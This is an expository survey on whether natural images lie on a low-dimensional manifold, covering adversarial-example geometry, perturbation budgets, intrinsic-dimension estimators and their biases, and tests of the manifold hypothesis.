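# Defining and estimating the natural-image manifold in adversarial robustness research

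## What does it mean to say that natural images lie on a manifold?

The manifold hypothesis in machine learning is the assumption that real data vary in only a few independent ways, even though computers record them as long lists of numbers. For photographs, this means that natural images lie on or near a curved, low-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of all possible images. Researchers often use this surface to explain adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that the correct label stays the same, yet a classifier mislabels them. The usual explanation is that the change pushes the image off the surface and into a region where the classifier had no training data. However, nobody has written down a mathematical description of this surface, and Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call the hypothesis controversial in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact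 on Learning*.

### Images as points

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each one is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If these numbers serve as coordinates, each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called pixel space. D stands for the dimension of pixel space, so D = 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and D = 150,528 for ImageNet, a larger collection that researchers usually work with at 224 by 224 pixels.

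The distance between two images in this space measures how much their pixel values differ. The adversarial literature mostly uses the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many others change.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". They took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest L2 change that would make the network output a different, chosen label. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, they produced pictures that look unaltered to a person but that the network labels "ostrich". The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable,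 yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Later work fixes a perturbation budget, the largest change that an attack may make. Common choices, which *VanillaBench* (2026) also uses, are an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. The L-infinity budgets are fractions of 255 because image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not interchangeable, since an attack that changes all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

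Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones fail. One ordinary network in their study classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. Networks trained to resist attacks do much better, but the accuracy of the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, still falls from 93.68% to 73.71% under attack.

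### A manifold that can be written down

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension near each of its points. The surface of a ball, for example, is curved and sits in three-dimensional space, but anyone standing on it can move in only two independent directions. This number is the intrinsic dimension, d. For data, Pope and colleagues define it as the number of variables needed to describe the distribution.

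A simple example is a set of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so that D = 784. Each shows a disc of brightness 0.75, with a slightly blurred edge, on a background of brightness 0.25. The disc's horizontal position, vertical position and radius determine the whole image. As these three numbers vary, the image traces out a three-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. The disc has to stay inside the frame, and its radius has to stay above zero because a disc of zero radius looks the same at every position. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) uses a richer version in which the brightness of the disc and of the background also vary, which gives a five-dimensional manifold.

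A set of images with sharp edges is not differentiable, so no flat patch approximates it well, even over a short distance. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) explains that blurring the images fixes this.

The starting image is now a disc of radius 7 in the middle of the frame, its edge blurred by a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one pixel. We take two steps of equal length from it.

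The first step moves the disc one pixel to the right. A thin crescent on its right side gets lighter, a matching crescent on its left gets darker, and almost nothing else changes. No pixel changes by more than about 0.19, and the L2 distance between the two images is about 1.2. The new image is still a soft-edged disc, so it is still on the surface.

The second step keeps the disc in place and lays a faint checkerboard over the whole image, adding 0.044 to every other pixel and subtracting 0.044 from the rest. The step's L2 length is √784 × 0.044, again about 1.2. No choice of position and radius produces a disc with a checkerboard on it, so this step leaves the surface. The nearest point on the surface is almost exactly the original disc.

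An L2 budget treats these two steps alike. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows the checkerboard and forbids the one-pixel shift, roughly the opposite of what someone who cared about discs would want. Neither norm depends on where the surface is.

At any disc, three independent directions run along the surface and the other 781 leave it. A random direction has, on average, 3/784 of its squared length along the surface, or about 0.4%. Whether a large gap between d and D is enough by itself to make classifiers vulnerable is a separate and disputed question.

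The surface is also curved. Averaging an image of a disc on the left with an image of a disc on the right, pixel by pixel, gives two faint discs, which is not an image in the set. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (Melas-Kyriazi, 2020) makes the same observation about photographs, noting that the pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image. Straight-line distance is therefore a poor measure of long distances along the surface. For example, once two discs on a plain background no longer overlap, moving them further apart does not increase the pixel distance between their images.

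Suppose a program picks the disc's position and radius at random from fixed ranges and renders the disc. The images then follow a probability distribution. The support of that distribution, which is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability, is the disc surface, so in this example the support and the manifold are the same. Every distribution has a support, but the support need not be a manifold, and it is uncertain whether it is one for photographs.

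### The informal case, and how far it goes

The argument that photographs resemble the discs usually rests on two observations, and Pope and colleagues repeat both.

An image filled with random pixel values looks like static. There are 256 to the power 3,072 possible CIFAR-10-sized images, a number with about 7,400 digits, and a person could sample them at random for a lifetime without seeing a cat. Melas-Kyriazi describes pixel space as almost entirely filled with images that look like noise. This is partly because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, whereas random ones do not.

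This observation shows that natural images take up a negligible share of the volume of pixel space, but not that they have fewer dimensions than pixel space. For example, a cube whose sides are nine-tenths as long as the full range of pixel values has all 3,072 dimensions of the space. It fills only 0.9^3072 of the volume, or about 1 part in 10^141, so in practice random sampling would never land in it. In a space with this many dimensions, almost any restriction leaves a tiny share of the volume, whether or not it reduces the number of dimensions.

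Most photographs also have close neighbours that are photographs. Dimming the lights, turning the camera a little or moving the subject changes the picture gradually, and it remains a picture of something. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) illustrates this with greyscale photographs of a car, taken every five degrees around a circle. Each photograph is a list of 110,592 numbers, but essentially only the camera angle varies. The photographs trace a curve that is far from straight. The 20 best-fitting straight directions (the principal components) together capture 91.5% of the variance, so a set with one degree of freedom can spread across many dimensions.

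So natural images are not isolated points, and at least some directions lead from one to another. But this doesn't establish whether those directions are few, whether a face has as many as a forest, or whether a path can lead from faces to forests without passing through static. The car is a favourable case because a single object has little freedom to vary. In a busy scene, you can infer little about the clouds in one corner from the pebbles in another. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) points out that pixels far apart tend towards independence, and that a set of fully independent variables cannot satisfy the manifold hypothesis.

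A further difficulty, especially important for adversarial examples, is that a photograph remains a photograph when a few pixels change by an amount too small to see, just as it does when the camera turns slightly. If the test is whether the result still looks like a photograph, tiny steps in every direction of pixel space pass, including checkerboard ones, so the set has the full dimension D. The second observation yields a thin surface only if we allow changes of viewpoint and lighting but exclude faint pixel noise, and the observation itself doesn't justify that choice.

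### Why robustness researchers took up the idea

The hypothesis is appealing because it divides a classifier's errors into those on natural images and those on images that never occur. The discs show why errors of the second kind could be common even in a very accurate classifier.

Suppose the task is to call a disc "large" if its radius is above 6. A classifier might compute the radius from the total brightness, subtract 6, add a constant K times the strength of any checkerboard pattern in the image, and answer "large" when the resulting score is positive. The strength is the sum of the pixel values with alternating plus and minus signs. This sum is practically zero for every soft-edged disc, so K makes no difference on any disc image in training or testing, and the classifier is essentially perfect. But adding the faint checkerboard from before, with its signs chosen to lower the score,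 gives a strength of about −34. With K = 0.1, the score for a disc of radius 7 drops from 1 to roughly −2.4, and the answer flips to "small". No number of extra disc images would have revealed this fault, because they do not constrain K.

Real networks are not this simple, but the same reasoning would account for how a network can classify almost 95% of test images correctly and then fail on every one of them under attack. Test images come from the same source as training images, so a test score doesn't directly measure how the network behaves on points away from that source. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes real images of cats and of guacamole as lying on a thin sheet. Above and below the sheet are vast regions of "pseudo-images" that the network labels as cats or guacamole although they look like neither.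 An attack can move a cat picture into a guacamole region with a very short step off the sheet, instead of moving it along the sheet to the real images of guacamole. That would also explain why the change looks like faint noise rather than guacamole.

The two kinds of error also seem to call for different remedies. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argue that mistakes on the manifold are ordinary generalization errors, which more or better training data should reduce. For mistakes off the manifold, several groups built defences that replace a suspicious image with the nearest natural-looking one before classifying it. Stutz and colleagues described the off-manifold account as widely accepted, but not everyone shared it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*,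 built an artificial data set whose support they knew exactly and found adversarial errors on that support.

### What is still missing

Anyone can check whether an image is on the surface formed by disc images by looking for a position and radius that reproduce it. No such check exists for photographs, and the claim that attacks leave the manifold has no definite meaning until three things are settled.

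The claim that natural images lie on a manifold is unclear partly because researchers define "natural image" differently. According to *Recomposed realities* (2025), some mean any photograph of any scene taken with a regular camera, while others mean images with the statistical structure to which human vision has adapted. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) also criticizes machine-learning researchers for often misusing the term "manifold", with no guarantee that the mathematical properties it implies hold.

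Another question is how to measure the set, since researchers only have a finite sample from it. Pope and colleagues concede that one cannot even be sure a data set resembles a sample from a manifold. In practice, researchers replace the unknown set with a stand-in they can compute, and the stand-ins vary widely. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), for example, defines an operation that moves an attacked image back towards the manifold, then approximates it by resizing the image or reducing its number of brightness levels.

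The last is who or what judges membership. A rule that allows only exact discs excludes the checkerboard image, but a person glancing at it might call it a disc. Adversarial examples, almost by definition, still look like ordinary photographs to people, so a human judge would tend to count them as natural images, while a strict enough rule about pixels would exclude them.

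## How many dimensions do image datasets have when measured by distances between images?

Researchers usually estimate the dimension of the set of natural images by measuring the distances in pixel space between each image in a dataset and its nearest neighbours. The best-known study of this kind estimated between 7 and 43 dimensions for common image datasets, far fewer than the number of pixel values in each image. Much of the argument for a low-dimensional image manifold depends on such estimates, so it matters how the methods work and whether their errors make the estimates too high or too low.

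### Counting neighbours

If points are spread evenly along a line, the number within a distance r of one of them doubles when r doubles. If they are spread evenly over a flat sheet, the count is multiplied by four, and if they evenly fill a solid block, by eight. In general, the count grows as r to the power d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. This growth doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, because the distances within a flat sheet are the same whether it sits in a space of three dimensions or 3,072.

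Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into an estimator. They take one data point and assume that the density of the data, f, is constant in a small ball around it. With n data points in total, the expected number within distance t is n f V t^d, where V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. As the ball grows, more neighbours enter it, and they model these entries as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently at some average rate. The rate at distance t is n f V d t^(d−1), the derivative of the expected count.

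The likelihood is the probability of the observed distances for given values of the unknowns, f and d. Suppose there are N neighbours, at distances T₁, T₂ and so on, inside a ball of radius R. The logarithm of the likelihood is the sum of the log rates at those distances, minus the expected count for the whole ball. The best value of f is the one that makes the expected count equal to the actual count, N. Substituting that value and setting the derivative with respect to d to zero leaves

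N/d = log(R/T₁) + log(R/T₂) + … + log(R/T_N)

The density no longer appears in the formula, which depends only on distances. In practice it is easier to fix the number of neighbours, k, than the radius, so R becomes Tₖ, the distance to the k-th neighbour, with k − 1 neighbours inside the ball. The estimate of d is then the inverse of the mean of log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over those k − 1 neighbours, where Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th neighbour.

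For example, if k = 3 and an image's three nearest neighbours are at distances 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00, the log ratios are log(1.00/0.80) = 0.223 and log(1.00/0.90) = 0.105. Their mean is 0.164, and the inverse is about 6 dimensions. If the distances are 0.95, 0.975 and 1.00 instead, the log ratios are 0.051 and 0.025, and the estimate is about 26. The estimate more than quadrupled although no distance changed by more than 0.15. In a high-dimensional set, almost all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the neighbours are at nearly the same distance and the estimate depends on small differences between them.

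An estimate of dimension from a single point and its neighbours is imprecise. Levina and Bickel approximate its variance as d²/(k − 3), where d is the dimension and k is the number of neighbours, so with d = 26 and k = 20 the standard deviation is about 6. They therefore average the estimates over all the points. This assumes that the images share one dimension, but even the classes of a single data set may differ in dimension.

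Averaging also introduces a bias, because the inverse of a noisy quantity is too large on average. With k = 3 and ideal data, the average estimate is twice the true dimension. Levina and Bickel note that dividing the sum of the logs by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes this bias. In 2005, David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed instead averaging the log ratios over all the points and then taking the inverse once. For the two images above, the plain average of 6 and 26 is 16, while their method gives about 10.

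The constant-density assumption is safer in a smaller ball, and the smallest usable ball contains two neighbours. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) built the two-nearest-neighbour method, TwoNN, on this idea in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, they compute μ, the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. If the density is constant out to the second neighbour, the share of points with a ratio below μ is F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d). Then −log(1 − F(μ)) = d log μ, so plotting the left side against log μ gives a straight line through the origin with slope d. The second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first in two dimensions and 2.7% further away in 26 dimensions.

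The line that TwoNN fits is sensitive to outliers. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with very long tails, TwoNN gave an estimate of 6.05. The estimate rose to 22.16 after Facco and colleagues dropped the 10% of points with the largest ratios, and they made this trimming part of the method.

### The figures for photographs

Pope and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood estimator, with MacKay and Ghahramani's correction, to seven well-known image datasets. For large ones such as ImageNet, they estimated the dimension at a random subset of images but searched the whole dataset for those images' neighbours.

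| Data set | Contents | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | photographed house numbers | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | everyday scenes | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
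| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

The order of the datasets is plausible, with digits at the bottom and varied photographs at the top, and apart from CelebA it barely depends on k. The estimates do depend on k, but much of that dependence may come from the arithmetic rather than the images. Multiplying each estimate by (k − 1)/(k − 2) turns the CIFAR-10 row into 26, 28, 28 and 27, which is almost flat. This pattern would be expected if the calculation divided by k − 2 and also averaged before inverting, which corrects for the same bias twice. The formula printed in the paper divides by k − 1, so the double correction is an inference from the numbers. If it is right, the ImageNet estimates should be between 45 and 52.

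Nobody could check these figures against a true value, so Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial photographs from BigGAN. This generative adversarial network (GAN), trained on ImageNet, turns a latent code of 128 numbers into an image. They set most of the 128 numbers to zero and varied the rest at random. The generator cannot raise the dimension, so images made with 10 free numbers have a dimension of at most 10.

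For pictures of basenji dogs generated from 10 free numbers, the estimates settled around 10 as the number of images grew. A further test used 10,000 basenji images for each count of free numbers. With k = 20, the estimates for 2, 8, 16 and 32 free numbers were 2.2, 11.8, 19.0 and 27.9. The true dimension cannot exceed the count of free numbers, but the first three estimates do, and the estimate for 8 exceeds it by almost half. The estimates then levelled off, at 31.9 for 64 free numbers and 31.3 for 128.

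The estimates may plateau near 32 because BigGAN draws basenjis in only about 32 independent ways, however many numbers it receives, or because the estimator cannot register more than about 32 dimensions with 10,000 images. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it gives only an upper limit on the true dimension, so it can reveal overestimates but not underestimates. When the estimates for pictures of coffee similarly stayed below 10, Pope and colleagues concluded that the generator was not using all 10 numbers, but the test could not rule out that the estimates were too low.

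In another experiment, Pope and colleagues set a lower limit on the true dimension by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. They drew the noise from a cube with a chosen number of dimensions, so the altered data had at least that many. With k = 5, the estimate was 27.6 for 256 dimensions of noise and 196.6 for 2,560, about a thirteenth of the lower limit. The estimates rose with the number of noise dimensions but were far too low, which they attribute to a shortage of samples.

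### Dimension and the number of training images

Pope and colleagues used the same generator to test whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, to tell basenjis from beagles in 32-by-32 images made with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers. With more free numbers, the network needed more training images to reach a given test error. They then kept all 128 numbers free and resized the images to between 16 and 256 pixels across, which had little or no effect on the number of training images needed.

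This result does not depend on the estimator, since the experimenters set the number of free entries themselves. The finding about pixel count is more limited. They resized the images by copying or dropping pixels, so a larger image contained more copies but no more detail. The experiment therefore shows that redundant pixels do not make learning harder, but it did not test whether learning gets harder when higher resolution reveals new texture.

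For real images, Pope and colleagues had to use estimated dimensions. They reduced MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to the same size and trained networks on five random pairs of classes from each. Datasets with higher estimated dimensions generally needed more training images. But some of the learning curves crossed when there were few training images, and the curves for SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their estimates implied. They concluded that intrinsic dimension is not the only property that matters.

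### Too few images

The estimator assumes that density is constant across the ball containing the k neighbours. The usual justification is that the ball is small, but in high dimensions it isn't, because halving the distance between neighbours in a d-dimensional set takes 2^d times as many points. For d = 26, the lowest of the ImageNet estimates and the highest of the CIFAR-10 ones, that is about 67 million times as many. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so halving the distances would take over 3 trillion.

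If a dataset of 50,000 points fills a d-dimensional ball evenly, the distance from the point at the centre to its nearest neighbour is roughly 50,000^(−1/d) of the ball's radius. This is about 3% of the radius in three dimensions but about 66% in 26 dimensions, where a "local" measurement at the centre therefore reaches most of the way to the edge.

This biases the result downwards. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, drew 500 points evenly from spheres of known dimension. The maximum-likelihood estimator gave 4.8 for five dimensions, 8.3 for ten and 13.5 for 20. Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, write that distance-based methods begin to fail systematically at about 10 dimensions, because the number of samples needed for an accurate answer grows exponentially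 with the dimension. Pope and colleagues' estimates for colour photographs are all above 10 when k is 5 or more.

Levina and Bickel acknowledged this bias and described it as common to all dimension estimators. They explained that it is difficult to correct by measuring the error on simulated data and subtracting it, because the error depends on how the data are distributed, which is unknown for photographs. They were not very worried, because they expected most interesting data to have a low dimension. That assumption is reasonable when choosing how far to compress a data set, but using it to support the claim that photographs have a low dimension would be circular.

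Erba and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using all the distances in a data set, not only the shortest ones. Their method assumes that the data look alike in every direction. On evenly filled cubes lying flat in a higher-dimensional space, 100 points were enough for an error of about 1%, almost regardless of the cube's dimension. Images were harder because the sets they form are strongly curved. The test images contained bright blobs with five degrees of freedom each, much like the discs described earlier. For images with three blobs (15 degrees of freedom), the local estimates varied by more than ten dimensions.

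### Noise and scale

Noise, by contrast, raises the estimates. *3L-D* (Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues, November 2026) presents images of scale-model landscapes taken in a light-proof box. Rueff and colleagues recorded each scene six times from the same position without changing anything in it, once in daylight conditions and then at five levels of night-time light. In daylight, the maximum-likelihood estimate from raw pixels was about 2.2 and the TwoNN estimate about 3.1. Both are low partly because successive video frames resemble each other. Under a simulated moonless, overcast sky, the estimates were between 31 and 36. Rueff and colleagues attribute the whole increase to noise in the camera sensor.

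Sensor noise varies separately in every pixel, so even a little of it gives a set of photographs the full dimension of pixel space, D, at a fine enough scale. The daylight images also contain some noise, but it has no visible effect on the estimate because it is small compared with the distance from one frame to the next. A nearest-neighbour method therefore measures the dimension at the scale of the typical distance between neighbours, and the size of the data set determines that distance.

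Facco and colleagues demonstrated this with 50,000 points on a flat sheet, with slight noise added in 20 other directions. When they used only about 1,000 of the points, TwoNN gave an estimate of 2. As they used more, neighbours came closer together, the noise began to affect the distances between them, and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the calculation on random subsets of different sizes and looking for a range over which the estimate stays constant. This works well when the noise is much smaller than the other variation. But a photograph has detail at every size, from the horizon to individual blades of grass, so there may be no clear gap in size between the noise and the rest.

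The scale also matters for adversarial examples. The nearest neighbour of a CIFAR-10 photograph is usually much further away than the usual L2 budget of 0.5. An estimate of 26 dimensions therefore describes how whole photographs differ from each other, but gives little information about the shape of the set within the region an attack explores. Diffusion models let researchers choose the scale by setting a noise level, and they give different estimates of the dimension.

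### Eight methods on the same images

Pope and colleagues had already found that the estimators disagree, which suggests that they don't all measure the same property of image data. TwoNN gave 15 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 was expected to have the higher dimension. GeoMLE, which adjusts the maximum-likelihood estimate for curvature and uneven density, gave 96 for CIFAR-10, while the standard version with k = 5 gave 21. Pope and colleagues preferred the standard version because the alternatives did worse on the basenji images with 10 free numbers.

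Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux made a wider comparison of eight estimators. Their image data included 698 pictures of a sculpted face, in which only the lighting and two camera angles vary, and 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. The table compares the results for these two image sets with those for the 20-dimensional sphere. The two image estimates for DanCo come from earlier studies that used an adapted version, because the survey's own runs often gave values close to the number of pixels.

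| Estimator | What it uses | Sphere (true d = 20) | Faces (3 expected) | Digit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | ratios of neighbour distances | 13.5 | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| TwoNN | the two nearest distances | 15.9 | 3.5 | 13.0 |
| MADA | growth in the count between two radii | 12.9 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| TLE | distances among the neighbours as well | 13.3 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| DanCo | distances and angles, matched to simulations | 20.1 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
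| Wasserstein | how quickly random samples come to resemble each other | 14.7 | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Local PCA | flat directions with substantial variance | 19.8 | 10.1 | 15.4 |
| CA-PCA | the same, adjusted for curvature | 20.7 | 25.7 | 84.7 |

The estimates range from 3.5 to 25.7 for the faces and from 7.9 to 84.7 for the digit. Most of this spread comes from CA-PCA. Without it, the estimates range from 3.5 to 10.1 for the faces and from 7.9 to 15.4 for the digit. But there is no good reason to exclude CA-PCA in advance, because it was one of the most accurate methods on the simulated shapes and the survey recommends it as a default, together with TwoNN. On the digit, the CA-PCA and TwoNN estimates differ by a factor of more than six.

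Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest that CA-PCA and local PCA fail on images because they count directions with noticeable variance. In a space with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, many tiny variances can add up and distort the count. This explanation is plausible, and it means that accuracy on simulated spheres is a poor guide to accuracy on photographs. Most of the methods that seem sensible on the images gave estimates that were too low for a 20-dimensional sphere, between 13 and 16.

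It is also unclear what a "sensible" estimate for the digit would be. The survey compares the results with an expected range of 8 to 11, but that range is itself an estimate, since nobody designed the handwriting to have a set number of degrees of freedom. The faces are a better test because the number of things that varied is known. Most methods give estimates somewhat above three. Levina and Bickel got 4.3 for the same faces and defended the figure by arguing that it takes several basic views to represent all the poses. This argument seems to confuse the number of straight directions the images spread across with the dimension of the surface they lie on. The photographs of a rotating car in the previous section also spread across many straight directions, but they lie along a one-dimensional curve. Levina and Bickel's estimate for video frames of a hand rotating along a one-dimensional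 path was 3.1.

The estimates tend to be too high for small sets of images with very few degrees of freedom, and too low for sets with dozens. Collecting more data helps with the low estimates, but in Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's simulations it did not help when the points were noisy. A small neighbourhood then contains mostly noise, while a large one is no longer flat. Another survey from the same year, *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025), says there is little guidance on how to use these estimators reliably.

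### The 2026 critique

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) make the stronger claim that common estimators do not track the true dimension at all. They criticize studies that measure the dimension of a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. These studies usually find that the estimated dimension rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones.

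Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next when the layer is a Lipschitz map, as almost every layer in common use is. A Lipschitz map never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than some fixed factor, so it cannot spread a line out into a sheet, though it can flatten a sheet into a line. The reported increases must therefore come from errors in the estimators. These errors must also vary in proportion, because an estimator that was always too low by the same proportion would still show the dimension falling or staying level.

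The theorem compares one layer with another, so it does not directly contradict a single estimate made from raw pixels, but some of their other findings do apply to such estimates. In one experiment, they drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of known dimension, with no network involved, and applied TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator. Both estimates fell further below the true value as the dimension rose, and changing k did not fix this. The number of coordinates made little difference. Researchers use these same methods on photographs, and the bias does not depend on where the points come from.

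Two other findings are harder to apply to images. Schulte and Rügamer show that the representations of text in a language model have a dimension of exactly zero, because there are only countably many possible texts and a countable set has dimension zero. They reject the same argument for stored images, which are also finite in number, because light varies continuously and the rounding of pixel values is a technical approximation. They also find that dimension estimates across layers rise and fall with how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. They propose that the estimators measure this evenness in networks, but they did not test whether it explains the differences between image datasets such as MNIST and ImageNet.

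Their theorem does have an indirect consequence for raw images. Researchers often treat nearest-neighbour estimates as lower bounds because the estimates are biased downward. If they are right, an estimate from any layer of a network is a lower bound on the dimension of the data at that layer and therefore, by the theorem, on the dimension of the input images. The peak estimate in the early layers would then be a better lower bound for photographs than the smaller estimate from their pixels. This argument fails if noise or curvature has inflated the peak estimate, and nobody has a reliable way to rule that out. Either way, an estimate such as 43 for ImageNet is not an upper limit on the dimension of photographs.

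## Do natural images form one manifold or many pieces of different dimension?

A single dimension for a dataset, such as 43 for ImageNet, makes sense only if the images vary in about the same number of ways everywhere, and they probably do not. Estimates differ between classes and between images of the same class, which is to be expected, for example because objects can hide each other. It is much harder to tell whether natural images form separate pieces, because a finite sample looks the same whether images between two groups are very rare or do not exist.

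### What a single manifold requires

A manifold has the same dimension at every point, but it can consist of separate pieces. Two separate spheres form a two-dimensional manifold, but a sphere and a separate curve do not form a manifold, because the curve has only one dimension. Researchers usually also assume that the manifold is smooth, which means that it has a tangent plane at each point that fits it more closely the nearer you get to that point. The surface of a cube is two-dimensional everywhere but not smooth, because it has no tangent plane at its edges.

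Splitting an adversarial attack into a part along the surface of natural images and a part that leaves it requires a tangent plane. If the dimension of the surface varies from image to image, so does the number of directions that leave it.

A finite dataset cannot refute the manifold hypothesis without limits on the manifold's shape, because a sufficiently tangled curve can pass through any finite set of points. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) therefore limit how tangled the manifold may be by capping its volume at V and requiring a "reach" of at least τ. The reach is the largest distance r such that every point less than r from the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. A sheet that folds back close to itself has a small reach.

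They prove that an algorithm can test the hypothesis from random samples, for any distribution inside a ball of radius 1. The user chooses d, V, τ and a tolerated mean squared distance ε between the data and the manifold. With high probability, the algorithm correctly reports one of two things:

- Some d-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C lies within a mean squared distance of Cε.
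- No d-dimensional manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ lies within ε/C.

Here C is a constant that depends only on d. In borderline cases both statements are true, and either answer counts as correct.

If δ is the accepted probability of a wrong answer, the number of samples is of the order of

n = [N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε², where N = V [τ^(−d) + (ετ)^(−d/2)]

The number of samples doesn't depend on D, the dimension of pixel space, but the formula has d as an exponent. With V = 1, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, it gives about 20 billion samples for d = 2 and more than 10^41 for d = 26. The number of arithmetic steps is exponential in n. These are worst-case guarantees, so a test that needs fewer samples or steps may exist, but the theorem doesn't provide a usable test for photographs.

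Even a positive result would not establish that the data have the same dimension everywhere, because the algorithm measures how far the data lie from the manifold but does not check whether they fill it. A curve drawn on a smooth sheet is at distance zero from the sheet, so it passes the test for d = 2, as does a mixture of curves and patches on the sheet.

Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, designed a more practical procedure that allows pieces of different dimensions. They sort the points by estimated local dimension, fit flat pieces to each group, and check whether the points lie further from these pieces than expected. They tested it on a sphere combined with a line and on a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge. Both are low-dimensional shapes with plenty of points, unlike sets of photographs.

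### Why small patches are a poor guide

The best-known manifold found in real image data comes from the work of Gunnar Carlsson and colleagues, who studied 3 by 3 pixel patches of photographs, each a point in nine dimensions. According to Fefferman and colleagues, the patches lie approximately on a two-dimensional manifold called the Klein bottle. This is a closed surface like that of a doughnut, except that one direction comes back reversed after a full circuit.

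A patch this small can hold little more than one edge or line, so two numbers describe it fairly well. One is the direction of the edge or line. The other is the patch's position on the continuum between an edge (dark on one side and light on the other) and a line (dark or light in the middle). Turning the patch by 180 degrees swaps the two sides of an edge but leaves a line unchanged, which explains the reversal.

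The Klein bottle result covers only high-contrast patches, which the researchers rescaled to a common brightness and contrast. If contrast can fall to zero, every patch fades to the same plain grey. The whole Klein bottle then shrinks to one point, and the set of patches is not a manifold at that point. Photographs contain many nearly plain patches, such as those from skies and walls.

Combining patches is a bigger problem, because the dimension of a whole image depends on which patches occur together, and a study of single patches doesn't measure that. A CIFAR-10 image has room for 100 non-overlapping patches. If each varied independently in two ways, the image would have 200 dimensions, several times the estimates from distances between neighbours.

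A set of patches can even be two-dimensional for a trivial reason. *Perturbation of the Eigenvectors of the Graph Laplacian* (2012) explains that the patches of a single, slightly blurred image form a two-dimensional surface because two coordinates specify each patch's position in the image. The same is true of any smooth picture, natural or not.

### Moving edges and hidden faces

Unlike the blurred discs in the first section, discs with sharp edges form a set that is not smooth anywhere. *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space* (Donoho and Grimes, 2005) shows this for a black disc sliding across a white background. A small shift r changes the picture only in two thin crescents, whose total area is proportional to r. Every point in the crescents flips between black and white, so the squared L2 distance between the two pictures equals that area, and the distance is proportional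 to √r.

Here, halving a small shift divides the distance by only about 1.4, whereas on a smooth surface it would halve the distance. The ratio of distance to shift therefore grows without limit as the shift shrinks. If we cut a path into n equal shifts, each step has a length of about 1/√n, so the total length is about √n, which increases without limit as n does. Every path between two different positions is therefore infinitely long.

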